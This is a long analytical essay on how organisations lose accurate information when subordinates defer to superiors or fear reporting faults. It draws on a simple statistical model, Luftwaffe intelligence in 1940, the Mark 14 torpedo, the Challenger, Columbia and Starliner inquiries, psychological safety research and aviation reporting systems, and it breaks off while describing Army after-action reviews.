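The following model is much simpler than Prendergast's. The right answer is x. The manager's view, m, is x plus an error, and the worker's evidence, w, is x plus a different error. The worker also has a noisy reading, z, of the manager's view, perhaps from a remark in the corridor or from reports the manager has praised. This reading equals m plus a third error. The errors are independent, and each has a variance (average squared error) of 1. Beforehand, nobody had any reason to favour one value of x over another, which statisticians call a flat prior.

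The worker earns most by reporting his best guess of m, and he has two clues to it. His reading z differs from m by one error, so its variance as a clue is 1. His evidence w differs from m by two errors, his own and the manager's, so its variance is 2. The best guess weights each clue by one divided by its variance:

report = (1 × z + ½ × w) ÷ (1 + ½) = ⅔z + ⅓w

Suppose an intelligence officer's evidence points to 900 enemy fighters, and he gathers that his chief believes there are 600. He would report 700, which gives the chief's view twice the weight of his own evidence. If he wanted only to be right, he would reverse those weights and report 800, because his evidence is subject to one error, while his estimate of the chief's view is subject to both the chief's error and his own misreading of the chief. Some deference is therefore honest, since the chief's opinion is also evidence, but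 the chief already has that opinion and needs the officer's.

A manager who knows how the worker composes his report can remove her own contribution from it:

3 × report − 2m = w + 2(z − m)

She is left with his evidence plus twice the error in his reading of her. The variance of that is 1 + 4 = 5, compared with 1 if he had simply reported w. If his reading of her has a variance of v instead of 1, the figure becomes 1 + 4/v, which gives the following results:

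| Variance of the worker's reading of the manager | Weight on that reading | Weight on his own evidence | Variance of what she learns from him | Variance of her final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reading at all | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 1/4 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 17 | 0.94 |
| 0 (he knows her view exactly) | 1 | 0 | Unlimited | 1.00 |

The manager learns less from a worker the more accurately he can guess her view. If he knows it exactly, he adds nothing, and the variance of her estimate stays at 1, as it would be without him. Even a worker who makes little effort can be more useful than a diligent one who conforms. If a salaried worker gathered evidence with a variance of 4 but reported it honestly, her final variance would be 0.80, slightly lower than the 0.83 in the middle row. A firm might therefore sensibly stop paying for apparent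 accuracy.

The manager may not notice the problem. In this version, she does best to average a conforming report with her own view, as she would with an honest one. Her estimate is therefore as good as the report allows. But if she thinks the report is honest, the worker's agreement will make her too confident, and she will believe the estimate's variance is 0.50 when it is really 0.83.

The top row of the table suggests an easy remedy, which is for the manager to withhold her opinion until she has the report. This is harder if her opinions are already well known.

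### What the model leaves out

Evidence that emerges later could change the worker's incentives. If the design fails, or the enemy arrives in large numbers, the manager can check the old reports and reward whoever was right. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argued from a free-market standpoint that firms full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, while governments have no such automatic check. But a firm's profits depend on thousands of decisions, so a loss seldom reveals which adviser slanted a report. War also punishes governments for false beliefs, though often too late to save the people who acted on them.

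A better-designed contract might also help. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz showed that an "integrity contract" can get a worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully. In the worked example, the manager could ask the worker for w and z separately, combine them herself as ⅔z + ⅓w, and pay him according to how close the result came to her own view. He could not then earn more by lying about either. But she would have to know how reliable each of his sources was, and he would have to tell her directly what he thought her view was.

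Some people also gain by disagreeing. Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men* argues that a person may defy an instruction so that others will think he is able, since only he knows how good his information is. Professional pride can also lead people to disagree, without any calculation. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told Congress that securing the country would take "several hundred thousand" soldiers, far more than the Pentagon had estimated. In The Bulwark's *Donald Trump, Gen. Kruse, and the Perils of Yes Men*, a retired general who was then on the Joint Staff recalls that the Defense Secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, marginalised Shinseki for it. The retired general thinks events proved Shinseki right soon after the army entered Iraq.

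Fear works differently from the loss of a bonus, because a frightened worker may say nothing at all. This silence is the subject of research on psychological safety. Other people believe the good news they pass on. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou modelled people who sincerely deny bad news, and found that denial is contagious when it harms others. If colleagues' denial makes a worker's own prospects worse, the truth becomes more painful for that worker to face too. A manager who promises not to punish honesty will learn nothing new from such people, because they already think they are being honest.

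### Luftwaffe intelligence in 1940

Josef "Beppo" Schmid, who ran the Luftwaffe's intelligence department from 1938, understood his superior, Göring, very well. He also worked in Göring's ministerial office for several years. According to Cox's *A Comparative Analysis of RAF and Luftwaffe Intelligence*, he soon had a reputation for "garnishing" his reports to make them more palatable to Göring. If flattery explained his mistakes about the RAF in the Battle of Britain, most of them should have made Fighter Command look weaker than it was.

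The July estimates below are from a report Schmid's department prepared on 16 July 1940. The August and September estimates are from Horst Boog's chapter in *The Battle Re-Thought* (1991), edited by Probert and Cox.

| | German estimate | Actual figure | Did the error make the RAF look weaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fighters, mid-July | About 900 | About 690 | No |
| Serviceable fighters, mid-July | About 675 | 622 | No |
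| Supply of men, mid-July | No difficulties | Serious shortage of pilots | No |
| Fighters built each month | 180 to 300, likely to fall | 450 to 500 | Yes |
| Fighters, early August | 400 to 500 | About 560 ready for combat, 200 more unserviceable | Yes |
| Fighters left, early September | 150 to 300 | About 560 ready for combat, 200 more unserviceable | Yes |

Historians disagree on some of these estimates. The Government of Canada's *Unrealistic expectations* (2020) says Schmid reported only 200 front-line fighters. Cox's figures are safer to use, because they come from a report that other historians printed in full, and 200 is suspiciously close to the monthly production figure that Göring received. The apparent fall between July and August may only mean that the Germans were counting different things.

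The July errors are hard to blame on flattery. Schmid overestimated the number of British fighters by about 30% and missed the shortage of pilots, which was Fighter Command's worst problem. His staff made much larger errors about production. Boog said in his lecture to the Royal Air Force Historical Society that German intelligence was usually realistic about an enemy's front-line strength but failed to judge its economy and industry accurately. The officers in charge had little training in economics, and they expected the war to be too short for British factories to matter.

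The September estimate did not depend on flattery either, because an honest calculation from the German figures would have produced the same error. Boog explains that Schmid started from his earlier figure for British strength and subtracted the aircraft the Germans claimed to have shot down. They claimed 644 for 12 to 19 August, when the British lost 141. The German estimate of production implied 50 to 80 new British fighters in those eight days, but the factories built about 120. If all the aircraft claimed had been fighters, Fighter Command would have shrunk by more than 560 on the German figures. On the British figures it shrank by about 20, before counting the damaged aircraft that workshops repaired and returned to service.

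British intelligence officers also accepted inflated claims, though they had no superior like Göring to please. Their department was independent of the air force's planners, and its head had the same rank as the Director of Plans. Between 8 August and 2 October, British fighter pilots and anti-aircraft gunners claimed to have destroyed 2,091 aircraft. Intelligence officers could confirm only 837 from wreckage and radio intercepts, and the true figure was about 1,300. They noticed the gap but looked for faults in their own sources rather than in the claims. In 1941, Fighter Command was fighting over France, where it could not count wrecks, and it believed it was winning a battle of attrition that it was losing.

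The British differed from the Germans more in how they treated a challenge. In June 1940 British intelligence officers credited the Luftwaffe with 5,000 front-line aircraft, about two and a half times the true number, and thought it could drop 4,800 tons of bombs a day. Lindemann questioned the tonnage at a meeting on 5 July. Group Captain Elmhirst, who headed the German section, first defended the figure and then cut it to 1,800 tons, using new evidence from decoded German messages. The Director of Plans welcomed the change and said he had always thought the old estimate too high. When General Felmy reported serious weaknesses in the Luftwaffe shortly after the war began, Göring and his chief of staff attacked him for it, and Hitler had him removed on what Cox calls a pretext.

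German officers who had better information did not always share it. Even outside the armed forces, more than a dozen intelligence agencies competed with one another, and ten bodies evaluated information about radar. General Martini's signals intelligence service knew that the British had radar, but Schmid's July report did not mention it. Cox thinks either that Martini's people had not told Schmid's department or that nobody there understood its importance. When Schmid learned that controllers on the ground directed British fighters by radio, he concluded that this tied the fighters to their own stations, as he already believed. In early August he told the German air commanders that mass attacks would overwhelm the system, but large formations were easier for the British to detect and follow.

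The best evidence of flattery concerns aircraft quality, which was harder to check than aircraft numbers. Schmid's July report rated the twin-engined Messerschmitt 110 above the British Hurricane. Göring took great pride in the units that flew the Messerschmitt, and Cox thinks Schmid was almost certainly softening an unpleasant truth. Combat exposed the Messerschmitt's weaknesses within days of the main attack on 13 August.

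Göring sometimes heard bad news. On 1 August, Field Marshals Kesselring and Sperrle, who commanded the two main air fleets facing Britain, told him they could muster no more than 700 serviceable bombers. "Is this my Luftwaffe?" he asked. Their figure was easy to check because it covered their own aircraft. In early September they disagreed about British strength. Kesselring said that Fighter Command was finished, while Sperrle thought it had 1,000 aircraft. Martini's service also had more accurate figures than Schmid's. Göring therefore had a choice of estimates and preferred the more optimistic one, so his subordinates' flattery cannot be the whole explanation.

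On 7 September the Luftwaffe turned its main effort against London, partly because it believed it could destroy the last British fighters there. Cox thinks the change lost the Germans the daylight battle, because it took pressure off the airfields the defence depended on. Boog thinks it mattered less, since Fighter Command could have withdrawn its squadrons beyond the range of German single-engined fighters. He also points to other motives for attacking London, including Hitler's anger at British raids on Berlin. By November, Luftwaffe staff had realised that Fighter Command was about twice as strong as they had thought.

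### Armies that put loyalty first

Some rulers openly choose officers for loyalty rather than skill. *The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge, 2015) argues that whether an authoritarian army fights very well or very badly depends on what its ruler fears. Officers who can coordinate an attack on a neighbouring country can also coordinate a coup. A ruler who expects a coup therefore has good reason to weaken his own army, unless he fears an invasion more and needs to strengthen it.

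Talmadge compared armies on four practices: how they promoted officers, trained soldiers, arranged command and managed information. A ruler worried about a coup may promote the loyal over the able, restrict large exercises, make commanders ask permission before they move, and prevent them from talking to one another. These measures make it harder to plot a coup, but also harder to fight a battle. Preventing commanders from talking to one another also stops them from comparing what they know, even if they are all willing to tell the truth.

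She tested the argument on two pairs of opponents: North and South Vietnam, and Iran and Iraq in the 1980s. The two Vietnams shared a language and much of their history, so a national talent for war cannot explain why one army usually fought better. Iraq allows a comparison over time, because Saddam Hussein relaxed some of his controls after defeats in 1986, and his best units fought much more effectively in 1988.

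This is good evidence that a ruler's fear of his own officers can damage an army, but weaker evidence about yes-men in particular. Rulers tend to change all four practices together, so it is hard to separate the effect of bad information from that of bad training. By 1988 Iraq was also better equipped and Iran was exhausted. Reiter, Downes and Harkness (2021), in *H-Diplo*, discussed another explanation, from Jason Lyall's *Divided Armies*, which links an army's performance to inequality. A ruler who wants loyal officers may well recruit them from his own ethnic group, and soldiers from other groups may then see little reason to fight for him. That would weaken the army even if its reports were candid.

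### The dismissal of General Kruse

In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), headed by Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, concluded in an initial assessment that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only months, according to the Saudi Gazette's *Pentagon fires intelligence chief after Iran attack assessment* (2025). President Donald Trump called this "flat out wrong" and insisted that the strikes had "completely destroyed" the sites. His Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, also criticised the assessment.

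About two months later, on 22 August, news organisations reported that Hegseth had dismissed Kruse. Military Times' *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency* (2025) cited a White House official and two people familiar with the decision. An agency spokesperson confirmed that Kruse was no longer director and that his deputy, Christine Bordine, had taken over. Hegseth also dismissed Vice Admiral Nancy Lacore, the chief of the Navy Reserve, and Rear Admiral Milton Sands, who oversaw the navy's special forces.

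The Pentagon announced in a single sentence that Kruse would no longer serve as director. The only reason Task & Purpose could report was a "loss of confidence", which might mean almost anything. Critics thought the reason was obvious. Warner (2025), in *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner*, accused the administration of treating intelligence as "a loyalty test". The retired general who had described Shinseki's treatment wrote in The Bulwark that Kruse had "presumably" lost his post for failing to echo the President at once.

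These accounts offer no direct evidence of Hegseth's motive, so "presumably" is the right word. The sequence of events fits the critics' reading, but two months passed between the assessment and the dismissal, and the two admirals removed the same day had no reported part in the assessment. Their removal could have been part of a general change of leadership or a wider demand for loyalty. Hegseth may also have thought that the agency had done poor work. Early damage assessments are often wrong, and a defence secretary may legitimately replace an intelligence chief whose judgement he distrusts. The dismissal is not evidence either way about how badly the strikes damaged the sites.

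Other officers may draw conclusions without knowing the motive. Trump had announced his view in public, so every analyst in the agency knew it exactly, as in the bottom row of the worked example. If analysts now believe that their careers depend on agreeing with him, he will learn very little from their next report. If they do not believe this but Trump or Congress thinks they do, an honest report that the sites were destroyed would persuade few doubters.

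## Reporting faults and reviewing operations

An honest subordinate may fail to correct an error if his superiors have another explanation for what he saw. Soon after the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, its submarine captains in the Pacific complained that their newest torpedo, the Mark 14, did not work. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, thought the captains were missing their targets. In fact the Mark 14 had three separate faults, and the Navy took 21 months to find and correct them all.

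### A torpedo with three faults

The Mark 14 could explode in two ways. A contact exploder set off the warhead when the torpedo struck a ship. A secret magnetic exploder reacted to the way a steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and set off the warhead beneath the keel, where ships had no armour. Each fault hid the next one:

| Fault | What hid it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The torpedo ran about 10 feet too deep | The recorder used in trials had the same error | Shots through nets, June and July 1942 |
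| The magnetic exploder went off too early | Torpedoes had been passing too far below the target | Captains' reports and decoded Japanese messages, to June 1943 |
| The contact exploder jammed | Magnetic explosions often came first | Shots at a cliff and drops from a crane, from August 1943 |

The torpedo measured its depth by water pressure. Its designers had moved the sensor towards the tail, where water flowing past the tapering body lowered the pressure, so the torpedo ran deeper than it was set to. At the torpedo's top speed of 46 knots, the pressure of the flow is equivalent to a depth of v² ÷ 2g, or about 94 feet. A pressure drop at the sensor of little more than a tenth of that would cause a 10-foot error.

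*Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's own history of the war, explains why peacetime trials missed this. The instrument that recorded depth was also in the wrong place and gave the same false reading. The torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, sometimes fired torpedoes through nets, but dismissed the results when they contradicted the recorder. Practice torpedoes carried buoyant heads so the Navy could recover them, while the real warheads had grown heavier. In fleet exercises, captains set torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damage, and nobody measured how far under they went.

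A warning came in 1938, when a destroyer command off California found that half its torpedoes had failed. Many came up from 90 feet of water with mud on their heads. The officer sent by the Bureau paid more attention to signs of poor maintenance than to the mud.

The magnetic exploder was tested even less. In May 1926 it sank an old submarine, and the Navy never again tried one with a live warhead before the war. *A New Perspective*, a later article that partly defends the Bureau, says there were two live shots that year, and that in the other the torpedo passed under the hull without exploding. With one success in two attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 99%. The Bureau also kept the device secret from the fleet, which trained with a dummy version until the summer of 1941. Britain, Germany and Italy already had magnetic exploders, so the secrecy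 mainly kept the device from the people who might have found its faults.

### Nets, cliffs and a crane

On 24 December 1941 the submarine *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four ships without a hit, although the captain had set up the last four shots perfectly. According to the naval historian Samuel Cox in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (2017), the Bureau first responded to such reports by blaming "operator error". The Navy removed several captains from command as incompetent or too timid. Cox thinks some of them deserved it, but the faulty torpedoes must have made their results worse.

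Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood took over the submarines in the south-west Pacific in mid-1942 and had a fishing net hung in a bay at Albany, Western Australia. On 20 and 21 June the submarine *Skipjack* fired three torpedoes through it. The first, set for 10 feet, made a hole at 25, and on average the three ran 11 feet too deep. By then American submarines had fired over 800 torpedoes in combat.

The Bureau rejected the result and suggested that Lockwood save his torpedoes, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. On 18 July he repeated the test with another submarine, *Saury*. It fired five torpedoes according to the Society and four according to the history website WW2DB, which reports that one missed the net and three went through at 21 feet instead of 10. On 1 August, after its own trials, the Bureau told the fleet that the torpedo ran 10 feet too deep, and captains could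 then correct for this by changing the depth setting. Three shots had been enough to justify the warning, because the error was much larger than the ordinary variation between torpedoes.

More torpedoes then reached their targets, but many others exploded early. One that explodes early but close to a ship looks much like a hit through a periscope. The captains believed that about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau, counting from their combat reports, put the figure at no more than 2%. On 9 April 1943 the submarine *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from short range. The crew heard seven explosions, but only one carrier was damaged, and only slightly. Intelligence later reported that all seven torpedoes had exploded too soon.

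Lockwood, who by then commanded all the submarines based at Pearl Harbor, used such decoded messages as an independent measurement alongside his captains' reports. On 24 June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines and destroyers to switch off the magnetic exploder. (The Bureau's history dates the order to 24 July.) The Bureau asked why, although in April it had recommended switching the device off for shallow shots. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had worked on the exploder before the war and now had Lockwood's old command, was outside Nimitz's authority. He kept the exploder in use until spring 1944 because he feared that if every submarine gave it up, the Navy would never return to the idea.

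With the magnetic exploder off, captains depended on the contact exploder, which also failed. On 24 July the *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at one of Japan's largest tankers. The first two salvoes stopped the ship. The remaining torpedoes struck it at close range from the ideal angle, but none exploded. The captain, Dan Daspit, took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where experts found nothing wrong with it.

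Lockwood's staff fired torpedoes at an underwater cliff in Hawaii until one failed, then recovered it and took it apart. The firing pin had moved but had not hit the primer hard enough. The pin slid at right angles to the torpedo's path, so a head-on collision pressed it against its guides, and friction slowed it. An older, similar exploder had worked in torpedoes that ran at about 30 knots. At 46 knots, a torpedo of the same weight hits with about 2.4 times as much energy (46² ÷ 30²).

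To confirm this, they dropped ten dummy warheads from a crane onto a steel plate, and seven failed to go off. The Bureau's history gives the height as 900 feet, and other sources give 90. A warhead would land at about 45 knots from 90 feet and over 140 from 900. The staff wanted to match the speed of a torpedo, so 90 feet must be right. Glancing blows caused fewer failures, so the captains who made a textbook attack had been the most likely to get a dud. Workshops at Pearl Harbor made lighter firing pins, and on 30 September 1943 the *Barb* sailed with 20 corrected torpedoes.

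### Why the Bureau blamed the crews

The Bureau had some evidence for its view. Some captains reported hits with more than 60% of their torpedoes and others with fewer than 10%, using the same equipment in the same waters. About 40% of attacks took place at periscope depth between seven in the evening and six in the morning, when it was hard to judge a target's course or see the result. Differences between captains explained part of the variation. But those differences could not show that the torpedo was sound, because a fault common to all the torpedoes would lower every captain's score and still leave some far ahead of others.

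The fleet's own figures were also misleading. In mid-1943 Lockwood's command reported only nine failures of the contact exploder in over 1,800 shots, with more than 600 hits. By those counts, about 1.5% of the torpedoes that struck a ship failed to explode, compared with 70% in the drop test. The test covered only head-on impacts, but that can't explain such a large gap. A captain who heard no explosion could easily record a dud as a miss.

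Some captains deliberately made the record less accurate. Nearly all of them asked to switch off the magnetic exploder, and when their superiors refused, some did it anyway. According to Cox, they then exaggerated the size of the ships they had attacked to justify firing more torpedoes at each. Disobeying probably improved their results in some attacks, but anyone who compared patrol reports to find out whether the exploder worked was comparing submarines that had used it with others that only claimed to have done so.

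*A New Perspective* argues that the Bureau was neither unresponsive nor bumbling, since it went on to produce much better exploders. But most of the paper's evidence comes from manuals dated October 1944 or later, after the fleet had corrected the fault. The Bureau's own trials in Chesapeake Bay are the better defence, because they ran at the same time as Lockwood's and also traced the duds to friction on the firing pin. Once both sides tested the same thing, their disagreement ended quickly.

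### Challenger

NASA, the American space agency, had the opposite problem with the space shuttle. Its engineers knew about the fault for years and kept accepting it. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the shuttle's booster rockets. On the second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded an O-ring, which the design did not allow for.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA by telephone not to launch the shuttle *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was for freezing weather, and the rubber seals in the booster joints were slower to spring back and fill gaps when cold. The engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F, the temperature at the coldest launch so far, after which they had found the worst seal damage they had seen. NASA managers challenged their reasoning, and one asked whether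 Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one of them told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat". About half an hour later the company recommended launching. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people on board died.

That evening the argument had centred on the flights with damage, and there had been damage on a warm day as well as on a cold one. The presidential commission on the accident, led by William Rogers, added the flights without damage and found a clear pattern:

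| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about one in 300. The commission drew the line between cold and warm after the accident, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it would have beforehand. Still, everyone on the call could have obtained the same figures, and leaving out the undamaged flights had hidden the danger.

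### Normalisation of deviance

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". On this account, the cause was pressure, and the remedy is to protect engineers from it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), after years of work in the archives and interviews. She found that the managers had not knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. They had followed the rules, and the rules had gradually let them accept more damage. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and described a sequence that recurred in the years before the accident:

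1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as an eroded ring.
2. They formally recorded that the risk had increased.
3. They reviewed the evidence and worked out why the damage had stayed within limits.
4. They formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew, and its safe return seemed to confirm their judgement.

Each decision looked reasonable because it differed only slightly from the last. An outsider who saw all the decisions together would have noticed that NASA started with a joint that was not supposed to erode at all and ended up arguing about how much erosion was safe. But paperwork and layers of review kept most outsiders from seeing the decisions together.

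Vaughan explains the years before 1986 better than the pressure account does, because Thiokol's engineers had approved earlier flights with damaged rings without being pressured. Her account fits the evening before the launch less well. The engineers had not come to regard freezing weather as normal, and their managers overruled them without any new data. Vaughan argues that they lost by NASA's usual standards, under which engineers needed numbers, because they had little more than two observations and a strong suspicion. That may be true, but managers also usually required a contractor to prove that it was safe to fly, and the head of engineering later testified that Thiokol had to prove that evening that it was unsafe.

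The two accounts lead to different remedies, and a sensible organisation would adopt both, protecting engineers from pressure and reviewing every accepted fault afresh. Protection does not help if engineers no longer see a danger, and a review does little good if managers can reverse its findings in half an hour.

### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint, created a new safety office and flew again in September 1988. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but could not see the damage.

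Over the following days NASA staff tried three times to get pictures of the wing from military telescopes or satellites. The flight's managers cancelled the requests on 22 January. They asked whether there was a formal requirement for the images, and the engineers could not show one without knowing how bad the damage was, which was why they wanted the pictures. Rodney Rocha, an engineer, drafted an e-mail that called the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to colleagues but never sent it, because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads. *Columbia* broke up on its return on 1 February, and seven more astronauts died.

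The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, the same reversal of the burden of proof as in 1986. It also found that foam had come off on 65 of the 79 flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and that managers had come to accept this as a maintenance problem. The Board, which Vaughan assisted, also gave weight to schedule pressure, since NASA had set a firm date in February 2004 for completing the core of the space station.

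Even a small chance of rescuing the seven crew members justified asking for the pictures, which would have taken little effort to get. The managers' strongest argument against asking was that the crew could not have repaired the wing, so the pictures would have made no difference. They had not studied whether this was true. When NASA did so for the Board, it judged that another shuttle might have rescued the crew, at considerable risk, if managers had learned of the damage within about a week.

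After months of debate, many engineers still doubted that light foam could break the hard panels on the front of the wing. On 7 July 2003 investigators settled the question with a test, as Lockwood had with his crane. They fired a piece of foam of the right size and speed at a real panel, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

NASA then set up a separate engineering centre and gave senior engineers authority independent of programme managers. It also photographed every launch from more angles and had crews inspect the heat shield in orbit. In July 2005 the new cameras filmed a large piece of foam coming off the first shuttle to fly after the accident. The foam missed the wing, but it showed that the first repair had failed. This time managers found out at once, and NASA stopped flights for another year.

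### Starliner

NASA's most recent inquiry concerns Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. It took off with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024, for a flight planned to last 8 to 14 days. As it approached the station, faults in its propulsion system left it temporarily unable to manoeuvre. The crew docked safely, and after weeks of tests NASA brought the capsule back without them in September. The astronauts came home in March 2025 on a SpaceX spacecraft.

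*NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'* (Wattles, 2026) reported that NASA at first let the Commercial Crew Program, the office responsible for Starliner, investigate itself. In February 2025 NASA appointed an independent team, which finished its report that November. NASA published the report on 19 February 2026 and reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which includes the losses of *Challenger* and *Columbia*. The crew had known on the way to the station that the flight was a serious mishap, but NASA took 20 months to record this officially.

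The investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing, poor leadership and a breakdown in culture. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had let its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts influence engineering decisions. He also said that over 30 launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", Michigan Public (2026) reported. According to Scientific American, people outside Boeing and the Commercial Crew Program felt excluded from discussions and worried about whether they were seeing all the data. Roulette, a reporter, wrote that the meetings about how to bring the crew home involved yelling and "unprofessional behavior".

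These findings contain elements of both explanations of *Challenger*. Starliner had had faults on its test flights since 2019, as Aerospace America notes, but NASA still put a crew on board. The goal of having two providers also created pressure. In a letter to staff that The Space Review quotes, Isaacman wrote that advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds".

But the Starliner meetings, though unpleasant, ended with NASA choosing the cautious option, as the people who objected to bringing the crew home in the spacecraft had wanted. Managers refused a request for a photograph during the *Columbia* mission, when meetings were orderly. The report is right to object to bad manners, which probably discouraged some people from speaking, but calm meetings are poor evidence that an organisation is listening to its critics.

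Isaacman took office in December 2025, so he was criticising his predecessors' decisions, which is easier than criticising one's own. But the team had already finished its report, so its findings do not depend on him. CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck* (2026) reported that NASA now plans to fly Starliner without a crew. No astronauts will board it until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

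### When good teams report more errors

Researchers on psychological safety study cases like Rocha's unsent e-mail. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can admit errors or object without being punished or humiliated. The management scholar Amy Edmondson began studying it after a result she did not expect.

In a study published in 1996, Edmondson compared eight units in two American hospitals. Nurses filled in a questionnaire about their team and its leadership, while medical investigators counted drug errors over six months by reviewing charts and visiting the units. The better-led units had more errors, though she had expected them to have fewer. Rates ranged from about 2 to 24 errors per 1,000 patient-days.

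Edmondson suspected that the better-led units were more willing to reveal their errors. She sent in a research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the questionnaire results. He observed the units, interviewed the staff and ranked each unit by how openly people there talked about mistakes. His ranking closely matched the ranking by detected errors. In the least open units, nurses described being blamed or treated like children for a mistake.

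Eight units is a very small sample, and nobody knew how many errors each unit had actually made. The study therefore makes a strong case that the counts were an unreliable measure of care, but it cannot show that the open units were safer. For example, if one ward makes 10 errors and reports 80% of them, its manager sees 8. If another makes 20 and reports 20%, its manager sees 4. A hospital that rewards low counts will reward the worse ward and discourage the better one from reporting errors.

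One way to detect unreported errors is to compare the number of minor errors reported with the number of serious ones, which are much harder to hide. If a ward has the usual number of seriously harmed patients but hardly any reports of minor slips, its staff are probably not reporting them. Another way is to check a random sample of records independently, much as Butt checked the bomber crews' claims.

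Edmondson's better-known study, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), covered 51 teams at an office furniture company. She measured psychological safety with seven statements, such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". She measured learning by asking how often the team sought feedback, discussed errors and tested its assumptions. People outside each team who managed it or received its work rated its performance. Teams with more psychological safety did more of this learning, and teams that did more of it performed better. Once she took learning into account, psychological safety had little connection with performance, which suggests that it helps by making learning easier.

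The outside ratings are a strength, but Edmondson measured everything at about the same time. Success may therefore also have made the teams feel safe, because a team that has just done well has fewer embarrassing mistakes to admit.

Later research has mostly found the same pattern, with the same weakness. A meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues (2017) combined the results of 136 samples, covering over 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. It found that psychological safety was associated with more sharing of information, more learning and better performance. Most of the studies were surveys, and many asked the same people about both the cause and the effect. This tends to inflate the correlation, because a cheerful person is likely to rate both highly. Sanner and Bunderson (2015) found a stronger link in complex or creative work, where there is more to learn. Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli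 (2023) found that in routine work, very high psychological safety was associated with worse performance. That would matter to an air force, which wants mechanics to admit mistakes but also to follow set procedures.

### Confidential reports in aviation

Airlines found a way to get error reports from people who had good reason to fear the consequences. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. They reported it to their company, which warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's pilots.

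The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA began to run it as a neutral party, under the name Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with their name on it. Experienced analysts read it and may telephone for details. They then return the identifying part of the form to the sender, remove other clues from the report, and add it to a public database. If the report describes an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

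The sender also gets some protection. If the FAA later learns of the violation from another source, it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided the pilot sent the report within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and the FAA can still record that the violation happened.

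The public gives up some punishments in exchange for learning about hazards. Full immunity would also protect reckless pilots, but without any immunity pilots would stop reporting. The conditions are meant to separate honest mistakes, which punishment does little to prevent, from deliberate violations, which it may prevent. The exchange also depends on the regulator's power to catch pilots, because one who could never be caught would gain nothing from immunity and would have no selfish reason to report.

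The reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. A sudden rise in reports about one airport may reflect a new danger or a campaign by a pilots' union. But a single good report can reveal a hazard that nobody had thought to measure, the kind that Bomber Command's statisticians missed.

### How the US Army reviews an exercise

An incident report depends on one person deciding to speak. In an after-action review, held soon after an operation or exercise, everyone who took part discusses what they planned, what happened and why. The US Army developed the method for its large training exercises and set it out in *A Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (1993).

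Before the exercise, the leader decides which tasks to review and against what standard, and places observers where they can watch those tasks. At the National Training Center in California, soldiers fight a resident "enemy" unit while lasers and sensors record who hit whom, so a commander who lost cannot easily claim to have won.

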